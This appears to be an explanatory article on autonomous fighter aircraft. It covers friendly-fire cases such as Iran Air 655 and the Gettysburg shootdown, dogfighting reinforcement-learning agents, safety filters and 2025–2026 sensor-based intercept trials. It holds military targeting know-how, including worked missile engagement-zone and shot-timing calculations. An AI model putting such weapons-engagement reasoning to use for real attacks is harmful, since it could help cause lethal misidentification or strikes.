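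Encrypted IFF has a different limitation, which is that it cannot clear airliners. If the 990 harmless tracks are 90 friendly aircraft and 900 airliners, the software falsely flags an average of 0.9 friends and 9 airliners as enemies. If 95% of friends reply correctly, interrogation clears nearly all of the flagged friends but none of the airliners, and about 48% of the remaining alarms are still false. Protecting airliners takes separate evidence, such as a civil code that matches a flight plan or a radar measurement of the aircraft's length.

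### Iran Air Flight 655

USS Vincennes was an American cruiser with Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missile control. On the morning of 3 July 1988, it was fighting Iranian gunboats and entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. At 10:17 local time, an Airbus A300 took off from Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai with about 290 people on board. Less than eight minutes later, the Vincennes destroyed the airliner with two missiles.

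According to the ship's recorded data, the airliner climbed steadily inside its airway and transmitted the civil code 6760 throughout. Much of the crew believed they were tracking an F-14, and in the final minute they believed it was descending towards them.

The error probably began with IFF. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification read a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his display as it left Bandar Abbas, but the range at which his equipment picked up replies did not follow the track automatically and stayed set to the airport for almost 90 seconds. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer,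 which matches replies to tracks, never attached a Mode 2 code to the airliner.

Sailors relayed the report of an F-14 over the internal voice circuits, and one of them labeled the aircraft an F-14 on a large display. An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the F-14 label stayed on the display.

Most of the remaining evidence fitted either kind of aircraft. The ship detected no radar emissions, but an F-14 could keep its radar off, and the airliner's weather radar, if it was on, pointed the wrong way for the ship to detect it. Nobody answered the radio warnings. The airliner's pilots were busy with the climb and air traffic control and were probably not listening, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. The ship's crew had a civil timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.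 It was also three or four miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide, which the captain thought unusual for an airliner.

In the last minute before the launch, a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Three colleagues supported him. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached this view independently. Navy medical staff suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distort what they read to fit that belief. If so, the four reports together were little stronger as evidence than one.

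USS Sides, 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Some of its crew recognised it from the code as a regular Iranian civil flight. The ship's captain judged the aircraft no threat because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships.

The usual traffic also made an airliner more likely than a fighter. The inquiry listed ten civil flights due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. F-4 fighters used the airfield too, and the battle with the gunboats made a military flight more likely than usual, so the odds in favour of an airliner were lower than ten to one. But US standing orders initially classed every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

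American commanders disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained an unidentified aircraft, assumed hostile, and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The rules required positive identification before an attack unless an aircraft showed hostile intent, and the captain had concluded that this one did.

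The US military conducted the inquiry itself, without Iranian evidence such as the flight recorder, and found no American culpable. Its account of the flight is still credible, partly because it contradicts the military's first claims. Crowe had initially said the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

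Software working directly from the recorded data would have avoided the worst errors. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis combat system alone. But Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large contact from a small one. Even with the correct altitude, a program that attacked any aircraft that came from Iran, kept approaching and ignored warnings would have shot down the airliner.

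The Vincennes had no aircraft in position to identify the contact by sight. An unmanned fighter could have approached the unknown aircraft to look, without risking a pilot.

### Friendly fire since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the ships that night. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. In 2003, US Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly jets that their software had classified as missiles.

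The cruiser Gettysburg had several ways to identify aircraft, but most of them were impaired at the same time. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that Link 16 and IFF had been failing for weeks. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was failing, so they had no reason to discount the lack of a friendly reply.

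The cruiser also had an automatic safeguard. According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on the naval history site Station HYPO, the ship sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile launch and cannot fire at a target that replies correctly. This protects a friendly aircraft only while the exchange works, because the system treats a failed reply much like no reply. An unmanned fighter with the same safeguard would have the same weakness.

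Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Navy's investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy listed too little joint training with the carrier group as one of the causes; the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. But better training would not have fixed the IFF software, which had the same problem on other ships. TWZ reported that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

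The evidence is weaker for a larger incident, in which three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) found this account plausible but could not confirm it.

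AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that sources who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine also pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. In June, however, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still called the Wall Street Journal's account uncorroborated. It also reported a claim by Iranian pilots that their own low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis. If the accounts of a Kuwaiti fighter are right, a trained pilot mistook three allied jets for enemies in a sky that also held hostile drones. An unmanned fighter sent to intercept drones would likewise have to tell allied jets from hostile drones.

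An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. US officials confirmed they were investigating friendly fire, possibly from another American fighter, but had not ruled out hostile fire or mechanical failure, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing*. Iran's military said another F-16 had shot it down, according to *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* (2026). One US official said near misses between friendly forces were common there because fighters get so close to the drones and missiles they are chasing that it is hard to tell them apart.

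### How much testing identification needs

Testers need hundreds or thousands of trials to show that an aircraft will rarely mistake a harmless plane for an enemy, so a few successful interceptions are not enough. If the software correctly labels 300 harmless aircraft in a row, in conditions like those it will meet in service, testers can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 in a row. Engineers could collect this data without firing anything, by flying near busy air routes with the sensors on and comparing the software's labels with transponder records.

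Tests of identification software would also need to include friendly aircraft with their IFF switched off and hostile ones that transmit civil codes. Locking on to a designated target doesn't test identification. The target in the Kızılelma's simulated shot was a Turkish F-16, which working identification software should have labelled a friend.

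## How does the software fly the intercept and choose when to shoot?

Once the fighter has an identified target and permission to attack it, it still has to reach a position from which a missile is likely to hit. Engineers usually divide this work into four layers:

- The task is what the aircraft should achieve, such as "intercept the two jets approaching from the north". A person normally sets it.
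- The tactic is the plan for achieving it, such as approaching from one side, firing at 50 km and turning away.
- The manoeuvre is the turn, climb or change of speed that the tactic requires at this moment.
- Flight control moves the throttle and control surfaces, many times a second, to carry out the manoeuvre without stalling or overstressing the aircraft.

Flight autonomy covers the last layer and mission autonomy covers the other three, although some programs merge neighbouring layers. Programmers can write the rules for a layer by hand or train a neural network instead.

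### Rules written by hand

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes several rule-based programs used as practice opponents in simulated dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). The simplest ones that reacted to an opponent ran three nested loops. The outer loop compared the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft and picked a speed and a change of heading from a handful of cases. For instance, if the opponent was more than 10 miles away and less than 60° off, it chose full speed straight towards the opponent. The middle loop held the chosen heading, height and speed, and the inner loop converted them into movements of the stick and throttle.

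A more advanced opponent used a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few states and follows a different strategy in each. When another aircraft closed in from behind, the opponent could switch to a state in which it slowed sharply so that the pursuer overshot.

State machines become hard to maintain as they grow, because each new state may need links to many of the others. Programmers of robots and video games therefore often use behaviour trees. The program runs through a tree of checks several times a second, in a fixed order of priority. For example, the aircraft evades if a missile is approaching. If none is, it fires if an authorised target is within range, and otherwise closes in. A programmer can add a new behaviour as a branch without changing most of the tree.

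An engineer can read such rules and trace a bad decision to the line that caused it. But the programmer has to foresee every situation, and the aircraft may change its behaviour abruptly when an opponent crosses a boundary such as the 10-mile line. An enemy who works out the rules can also exploit them.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives the state of the world, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Training gradually adjusts it towards actions that lead to more reward in total. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives an unusually complete account of an agent that Lockheed Martin built for simulated gun fights between F-16s.

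The state included the position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft, and the controlled aircraft's fuel and thrust. The actions set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. Lockheed trained three networks to fly the aircraft, one to settle behind the opponent, one to take aggressive shots at close range, and one to favor safer shots. A fourth network, the selector, chose among the three ten times a second.

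The selector's reward at each step was roughly

r = −θ/180 + 5A − 5B − 4C

Here θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. A is 1 when the agent has its guns aimed at the opponent, B is 1 when the opponent has its guns aimed at the agent, and C is 1 when the agent flies below about 1,300 feet. Otherwise they are 0. The real formula uses smooth curves in place of these switches. An agent pointing 90° away from its opponent gets −0.5 if neither can fire at the other. If it turns and aims its guns at the opponent, it gets almost +5.

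The formula also shows that a penalty discourages an agent from breaking a rule but does not forbid it. An agent with its guns on the opponent at 1,200 feet gets 5 − 4 = +1, so it still gains by flying too low. A rule such as "never fire without authorisation" therefore needs a separate check that no reward can outweigh.

The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, but it discounts later ones. Lockheed multiplied each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. For the networks that flew the aircraft, a reward five seconds away counted about 8% as much as an immediate one. For the selector, which made fewer decisions per second, it counted about 61% as much, so the selector could give more weight to a good position a few seconds later.

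An agent that always fights the same opponent learns to beat only that one. Self-play supplies better opponents as the agent improves. DeMay and colleagues had the newest agent fight frozen copies of its predecessors, and when it won often enough, the system added a copy of it to the group. The system chose strong opponents more often but kept some weaker ones, because an agent that trains only against its latest copy can forget how to beat older tactics. Lockheed added 30 other opponents, including imitations of its competitors' agents. Each network that flew the aircraft took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week.

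The two teams disagreed about how much human advice to put into the reward. Lockheed used detailed rewards because an untrained agent would rarely score a hit by chance, and to pass on pilots' knowledge. DeMay and colleagues warned that such rewards often encourage unintended behaviour and may keep the agent from finding better tactics. They preferred to train the agent on easy versions of the fight first and gradually make them harder. Lockheed's agent did very well in competition, so detailed rewards can work, but nobody tested the two methods with everything else held equal.

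### When to take the shot

A missile's engagement zone is the region around the launching aircraft within which the missile can reach a given target. It depends on the height and speed of both aircraft and, above all, on what the target does after launch.

Suppose a missile averages 900 metres per second and can manoeuvre for 60 seconds after launch, so it can fly 54 km. A target that keeps flying towards it at 250 metres per second covers 15 km in that time, so the fighter can launch from up to 69 km away. But if the target starts a 5 g turn at launch, it reverses course in 16 seconds and can flee 11 km in the remaining 44 seconds. The fighter would then have to launch from within about 43 km. Pilots call the region inside this limit the no-escape zone. The missile also has a minimum range, because it needs time to arm itself and turn.

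Between 43 and 69 km, the fighter can fire now and hope that the target does not turn, or wait for a better shot and risk being hit first. A simple calculation compares the two. Let p₁ be the chance of a hit now, p₂ the chance of a hit later, q the chance of losing the fighter while it waits, and L the fighter's value relative to the target's. Waiting is better if

(1 − q) p₂ − q L > p₁

With p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.8 and L = 1, the fighter should wait if the chance of losing it is below about 22%. If the fighter is worth half as much as the target, the limit rises to about 31%. An air force that places a lower value on its unmanned fighters can therefore let them hold their fire for longer. The calculation leaves out the number of missiles remaining, the danger after an early shot, and the chance that a missile will force the target to turn away even if it misses.

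Before firing, the software should also plan how the fighter will fly after launch. If the fighter fires from 60 km at an approaching target, the missile takes about 45 seconds to get within 8 km of the target, where its own small radar can take over. Until then, the fighter sends it corrections. If the fighter flies straight ahead during this time, it ends up about 37 km from the target, well inside the no-escape zone of an identical enemy missile. If it turns 50° aside at launch, it can usually keep the target within its radar's view and ends up about 42 km away, roughly on the edge of that zone.

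### The AlphaDogfight Trials, 2020

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. Eight teams, from a university institute to Lockheed Martin, entered agents that flew simulated F-16s one against one. In preliminary events in November 2019 and January 2020, the agents fought programs written by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and in a later scrimmage they fought each other. The final took place online on 18–20 August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed 16–4 in the deciding match.

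Heron's agent then fought a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, who flew with a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, which began from neutral positions at different heights. It scored mostly with accurate head-on gun attacks as the aircraft first met. In the last fight, the pilot survived these attacks by manoeuvring hard out of the agent's plane of turn, but he still lost.

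Luck is unlikely to explain the 5–0 result. If the pilot and the agent had been equally good, the agent would have had about a 3% chance of winning 5–0, and Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

The simulator used in the trials gave the agents the opponent's exact position, velocity and attitude, without any sensor noise. The human pilot saw similar information in his headset, but he had to read it and react, while an agent like Lockheed's adjusted its controls 50 times a second. The simulated gun also made hits easier. An aircraft lost health whenever it was within a 2° wide cone ahead of its opponent's nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet, and there were no bullets to aim or run out of. The agents also weren't trained in the safety rules that real pilots follow, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown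 fighter jet* (2024). The trials therefore showed that software could aim a gun better than a human when it knew exactly where its opponent was, but they didn't test detection, identification or missiles.

### Learned software in a real F-16

The trials were preparation for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which moved learned agents from simulators into aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in early December 2022. The aircraft first flew against simulated adversaries, then fought a crewed F-16 over two weeks in September 2023.

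The X-62A made 21 test flights in the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Two pilots on board switched between agents and could disengage them at any time, but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024) in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The jets began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which they came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in 1.1 seconds.

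The Air Force has not published how many of the fights the software won. The flights mainly tested safety, and they are good evidence of it, at least for a small number of flights with pilots on board.

The X-62's flights against a crewed F-16 are weak evidence of target acquisition, because the F-16 transmitted its own position. In TWZ's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*, the programme manager explained that engineers fitted pods to both jets and that a data link carried the F-16's position and motion to the agent. He added that the data were noisier than in a simulator. Kohler, a spokesman for the test wing, later gave a different account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, saying that people locked on to the targets while the software flew. The programme manager's account is more detailed and probably more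 reliable. In both accounts, the agent did not have to find its opponent.

The X-62A had no sensors that could track an opponent throughout a dogfight. A radar in the nose covers only a cone ahead of the aircraft, and the opponent is often above, beside or behind it. The X-62A has since used its own infrared sensor to intercept crewed jets, in 2026 tests that did not involve dogfighting.

### From simulator to aircraft

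A learned agent may do badly in a real aircraft because it has adapted to its simulator's errors. For example, a simulated jet might respond to the stick a tenth of a second sooner than the real one, and an agent trained on it would keep turning the real jet too far and then correcting.

Engineers can reduce the gap by making the simulator more accurate. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing* used a model of the X-62A to test safety software. The model combines many simple models derived from flight data at different speeds and heights, and it includes time delays. A second method, called domain randomisation, varies the simulator from one training fight to the next. The aircraft may be a little heavier or slower to respond, or the sensors may be noisier, so the agent has to learn a way of flying that works across the whole range. Lockheed listed domain randomisation among its next steps after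 the trials.

Lockheed found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. These differences, repeated 50 times per simulated second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. Lockheed fixed this by cutting the state values to six decimal places and the actions to two.

The head of the test pilot school said that real flights still produced many deviations from the simulations. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that the X-62A was useful partly because engineers could swap autonomy programs in minutes, and so apply what they learned on one flight to the next. Stickney reports in *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* that a Lockheed agent trained in simulation also flew missile-evasion tests on the aircraft in February 2026.

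### Safety software that overrides the controller

Nobody can test a large neural network in every situation it may encounter. Engineers therefore often put a simpler program between the network and the aircraft to check each command and change any that would be dangerous. This is called run time assurance.

A system of this kind already protects human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) recounts how an instructor called three times on the radio for another jet to pull out of a dive. Around the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the jet level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

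That system does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit, such as its height above a minimum altitude. The filter then picks the command closest to the one the network asked for, on condition that

dh/dt ≥ −α h

The maximum rate at which h may fall is proportional to the margin that remains. If α is 0.1 per second and the aircraft is 1,000 metres above its minimum altitude, it may descend at up to 100 metres per second. At 100 metres above the minimum, the limit is 10 metres per second, and at the minimum the aircraft may not descend at all. The same formula can keep the aircraft away from another jet or inside a boundary on the map.

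A jet cannot stop a dive instantly, so this simple version may require more than the aircraft can do. Some designs add a backup manoeuvre, such as turning away from the boundary. The filter keeps checking whether the manoeuvre would still work, and blends it in as the margin shrinks. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of flights with such a filter on the X-62A. The filter passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits.

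In those tests the filter corrected the commands of human pilots. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a filter over a neural network, but only in simulation. The team had to tune the filter to keep the aircraft within its limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a hypothetical flight test, proposed testing the filter with both a scripted controller and the network, and keeping a safety pilot ready to take over.

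A filter could also block a missile launch outside a permitted area or against a track without an authorisation. But it relies on the same tracks as the rest of the software, so it would not catch a track swap.

### Why combat beyond visual range is harder

According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), most machine-learning research on air combat has focused on dogfights. Dogfights are easier to simulate because the two aircraft can see each other and the effect of a good turn shows within seconds.

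At long range, the agent has to act even though its tracks may be late, wrong or missing. They may not show how many enemies there are or whether one of them has fired. The agent must also decide when to switch on its radar, which improves its tracks but reveals the fighter's position.

The reward also arrives much later. With the discount Lockheed used, a hit 60 seconds after launch would count for only about 0.2% as much as an immediate one, even at ten decisions a second. Engineers can weaken the discount or let the agent decide less often, but this makes it harder to work out which earlier actions led to the hit.

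The number of choices grows quickly as more aircraft join the fight. If four fighters can each fire at one of four targets or hold their fire, they have 625 combinations at every moment, not counting the choice of where to fly. They also have to avoid wasting two missiles on the same target, possibly without a reliable data link.

Researchers have tried learned agents on this problem, at first mostly in simulation. In *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) proposed using self-play to look for new tactics and later comparing the agent with real pilots. In December 2022, agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory flew the X-62A in one-on-one engagements beyond visual range, but against a simulated adversary. In 2025, Saab had an agent fly a crewed Gripen E fighter in one-on-one engagements beyond visual range.

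DARPA has spent over $132 million on its current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR). DARPA's *AIR* lists the difficulties that earlier research avoided, including real sensors, larger engagements and deception. The programme uses ordinary F-16s with an added autonomy kit, so the AI agents get the same radar picture as a pilot. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026).

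The first flight with an agent in control took place in July 2026 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A test pilot took off, handed over control and took it back to land. The programme's manager told Aerospace America that the agents are to progress much as student pilots do, from dogfights to one-against-one fights at growing distances, and then to two against two and four against four. The fights will also include electronic warfare and simulated missiles at some stage. His successor told the defence publisher Shephard that the programme plans to move from single aircraft to several (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*).

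In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. The July flight showed that the kit works and that an agent can fly an ordinary F-16. The later flights are meant to show whether agents can fight well with an ordinary F-16's sensors.

### A common interface for different aircraft

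An air force that buys an aircraft and its mission software from one company may need that company for every change. To avoid this in the CCA programme, the US Air Force owns a standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). It specifies how mission autonomy, the software that chooses tactics and manoeuvres, exchanges data with the rest of the aircraft. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight autonomy, and a different company can supply the mission autonomy.

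Five companies originally worked on the CCA's mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. In February 2026 the Air Force named two of them, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021. Collins's Sidekick software was flying on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's software was flying on Anduril's YFQ-44A. The Air Force called these flights semi-autonomous, and DefenseScoop reported that a ground operator directed the YFQ-42A during its test.

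Both programs have since flown on both types of aircraft, according to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a web page that summarises an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. If so, this is the best evidence that the interface works. The US Navy is adopting it too. In *AI-enabled autonomy demonstration conducted by U.S. Navy for Collaborative Combat Aircraft effort*, Taylor (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which two of the Navy's jet-powered target drones flew with Shield AI's Hivemind software, alongside a virtual F/A-18 and against two simulated adversaries. Taylor says the test also advanced the A-GRA interfaces.

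The standard lets the Air Force choose the aircraft and the software separately. On 28 September 2026 its head of fighter programmes said it was close to picking a software supplier, according to Shephard's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. The common interface ensures only that the aircraft and software can exchange data. Aircraft may still differ in turn rate and sensor range, so software trained to time its shots on one may fire too early or too late on another. Each combination therefore needs its own flight tests.

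## What have trials with the aircraft's own sensors shown?

Between May 2025 and April 2026, companies and test units in Sweden, Türkiye and the United States flew aircraft that tracked a real jet with live sensor data, without firing a missile. The MQ-20 and the Kızılelma were uncrewed, while the X-62A and a Swedish Gripen E carried a pilot. In the X-62A's 2023 dogfights, the opposing F-16 transmitted its own position to the software. The later trials are better evidence of target acquisition because sensors supplied at least part of the tracking data.

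Two of the four questions have much the same answer in all of these trials. The organisers chose the target beforehand and knew what it was, and none reported having the software identify it. Any shots were simulated, so nobody had to authorise a real attack. The trials differ mainly in who found the target and how much of the remaining work the software did.

### The HAVE HEAT flights

In April 2026, the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew the X-62A at Edwards Air Force Base in California with Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared search and track sensor, under the aircraft. The Air Force called the test HAVE HEAT and announced it on 4 August. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the pod tracked a T-38, a crewed jet trainer, and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into "a tactical intercept position". The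 agent completed 27 intercepts over eight flights.

According to Lockheed Martin, the pod tracked the other aircraft, and the agent began work once it had a track to follow, whereas The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’* credited the AI with both spotting and tracking. Lockheed Martin did not say whether a person first pointed the pod at the right part of the sky, and it did not mention a simulated shot. HAVE HEAT therefore clearly tested tracking and manoeuvring, and may have tested searching and detecting, but it tested none of the other steps of an engagement.

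The Air Force confirmed less than many news reports suggest. Its spokesman, Kohler, reported in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that AI agents took in live infrared data and directed the X-62A to intercept "an airborne target" in real time. He did not say how many intercepts or flights there were, or name the T-38. Those details came from Lockheed Martin, which made both the pod and the agent. In *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, Ryan (2026) credited the figure of 27 intercepts to the Air Force, while DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) credited it to an unnamed press release. The figure is probably right, since the Test Pilot School operates the aircraft and would know if it were wrong, but it is the manufacturer's own count.

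These flights were new because they used live sensor data. Engineers usually feed the X-62A simulated data, which New Atlas defends as ordinary engineering practice because it lets them test one part of a system while holding the rest constant. But an agent trained only on smooth tracks might turn needlessly every time a real track jumps. The 27 intercepts suggest that Lockheed Martin's agent could handle these jumps, at least with one sensor and one type of target.

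An unmanned fighter's software would have to control the pod as well as use its data, but neither Kohler nor Lockheed Martin mentioned the agent doing so. The Air Force plans to fit the X-62A next with PhantomStrike, an AESA radar that weighs less than 150 pounds. When the Air Force first asked companies about such a radar in 2024, it wanted software that could process the raw radar data and control the radar directly, including in modes it described as "inaccessible or unachievable by human use" (quoted in The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026).

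### The MQ-20's simulated shot

General Atomics reported in *GA-ASI Makes Another Autonomous Aerial Intercept in Company-Funded Demo with MQ-20 Avenger* (2026) that, in its own trial, its unmanned MQ-20 had used an Anduril infrared sensor against a crewed jet that played the enemy. The software established a track, calculated an intercept and simulated firing a weapon, all "without human intervention".

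General Atomics also claimed that the MQ-20 had "passively" ranged the target. An infrared sensor does not measure distance, so the software must have worked it out indirectly. The company did not say how accurate the result was.

An error in the estimated distance can make a simulated shot count as a hit when a real missile might have missed. Suppose a missile can reliably catch a fleeing target from 43 km, and the software puts the target at 40 km when it is really at 50. The software fires too early, but if the simulation uses the same wrong distance to score the shot, it still records a hit. General Atomics stated that its simulated shot, "if real, would have destroyed the target", but it did not say how it had calculated this, how far away the target was or whether the target's pilot tried to escape.

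General Atomics paid for this flight, and no air force has published an account of it. FlightGlobal attributed the claims to the company. New Atlas added that telemetry had confirmed the kill, though General Atomics had not said so, and gave 18 January, the date of the announcement, as the date of the flight.

The phrase "without human intervention" also leaves unclear what people had authorised. The test team planned the mission at a control station and loaded it onto the aircraft before take-off. The same behaviour with a real missile would be semi-autonomous under US policy if the plan specified that particular jet as the target, but autonomous if the plan was for the MQ-20 to attack whatever it found in an area. General Atomics did not say which it had tested.

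The operators did set geographical limits by marking keep-in and keep-out zones, and the company reported that the MQ-20 obeyed both throughout. Such limits are a useful form of human control, partly because engineers can easily check compliance by laying the flight path over a map. But they limit only where the aircraft goes. A fighter 5 km inside its zone could fire a missile at a target 30 km outside it. To contain an attack, the operators would also have to limit where the target may be when the fighter shoots and where the missile may fly.

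General Atomics had already announced an autonomous intercept in June 2025. *Newest Groundbreaking GA-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down* (2025) reports that the MQ-20 intercepted two real aircraft and took a simulated shot. The MQ-20 also switched mid-flight from the government's autonomy software to Shield AI's Hivemind, which then flew a similar mission. This is good evidence that the software is interchangeable. However, the company did not name the sensor that supplied the tracks, and they may have come over a data link, so the flight is weak evidence that the MQ-20 could find a target itself.

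### Kızılelma's radar lock on an F-16

In November 2025, the Kızılelma used its Murad radar to detect and lock on to a Turkish Air Force F-16 at "30 miles", according to Baykar, which did not specify land or nautical miles. TRT Afrika's *Türkiye's Kizilelma rules skies* gave the distance as 48.2 km, which assumes land miles. Pilots normally use nautical miles, which would make it almost 56 km.

A radar measures distance directly, so this trial avoided the MQ-20's ranging problem. The trial also tested the connection between the aircraft and its weapon, which matters because a precise track is useless if the missile receives it late or decodes it incorrectly. Once the radar had locked on, the Kızılelma sent the F-16's position and velocity to the Gökdoğan missile under its wing, then simulated a launch.

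Baykar did not say that 30 miles was the radar's maximum range. If it was close to the maximum, the radar could not support shots at the missile's full advertised range of more than 65 km. It would also have difficulty detecting stealthy aircraft, because a target with a hundredth of the F-16's radar cross-section would have to come within about 15 to 18 km to return an equally strong echo.

Baykar's announcement is much weaker evidence of autonomy. The company wrote that the aircraft detected the target, locked on and fired, but did not call any of these actions autonomous or say who had commanded them. An operator at a console could have pointed the radar, selected the F-16 and ordered the simulated shot. Baykar called the F-16 "highly maneuverable" but did not say whether its pilot had tried to break the lock.

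The first F-16 played the enemy, while a second flew in close formation with the Kızılelma as a friendly aircraft. Because both were F-16s, even perfect recognition of aircraft type would not have distinguished friend from enemy. The Turkish Air Force supplied both jets and presumably knows how the test went, but the published details come from Baykar, and TRT Afrika attributed its report to the company.

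### Centaur on the Gripen E

Centaur is an AI agent for combat beyond visual range, built by the German defence company Helsing. In *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, Felstead (2025) reports a Helsing vice president's estimate that self-play had given Centaur the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab made three flights with Centaur on a Gripen E, a crewed fighter, in a project that Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for. On the third flight, Centaur faced a real, piloted Gripen D. Saab varied the starting distances, speeds and angles between the two aircraft.

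Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled when to fire a simulated missile, and a pilot in the cockpit fired it. The companies described the firing step more clearly than the organisers of the other trials did. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Saab (2025) reported that the third flight used sensor data to track the Gripen D, and Helsing (2025) described "native inputs from Gripen onboard sensors". Neither company said whether Centaur used the Gripen E's radar, its infrared sensor or both.

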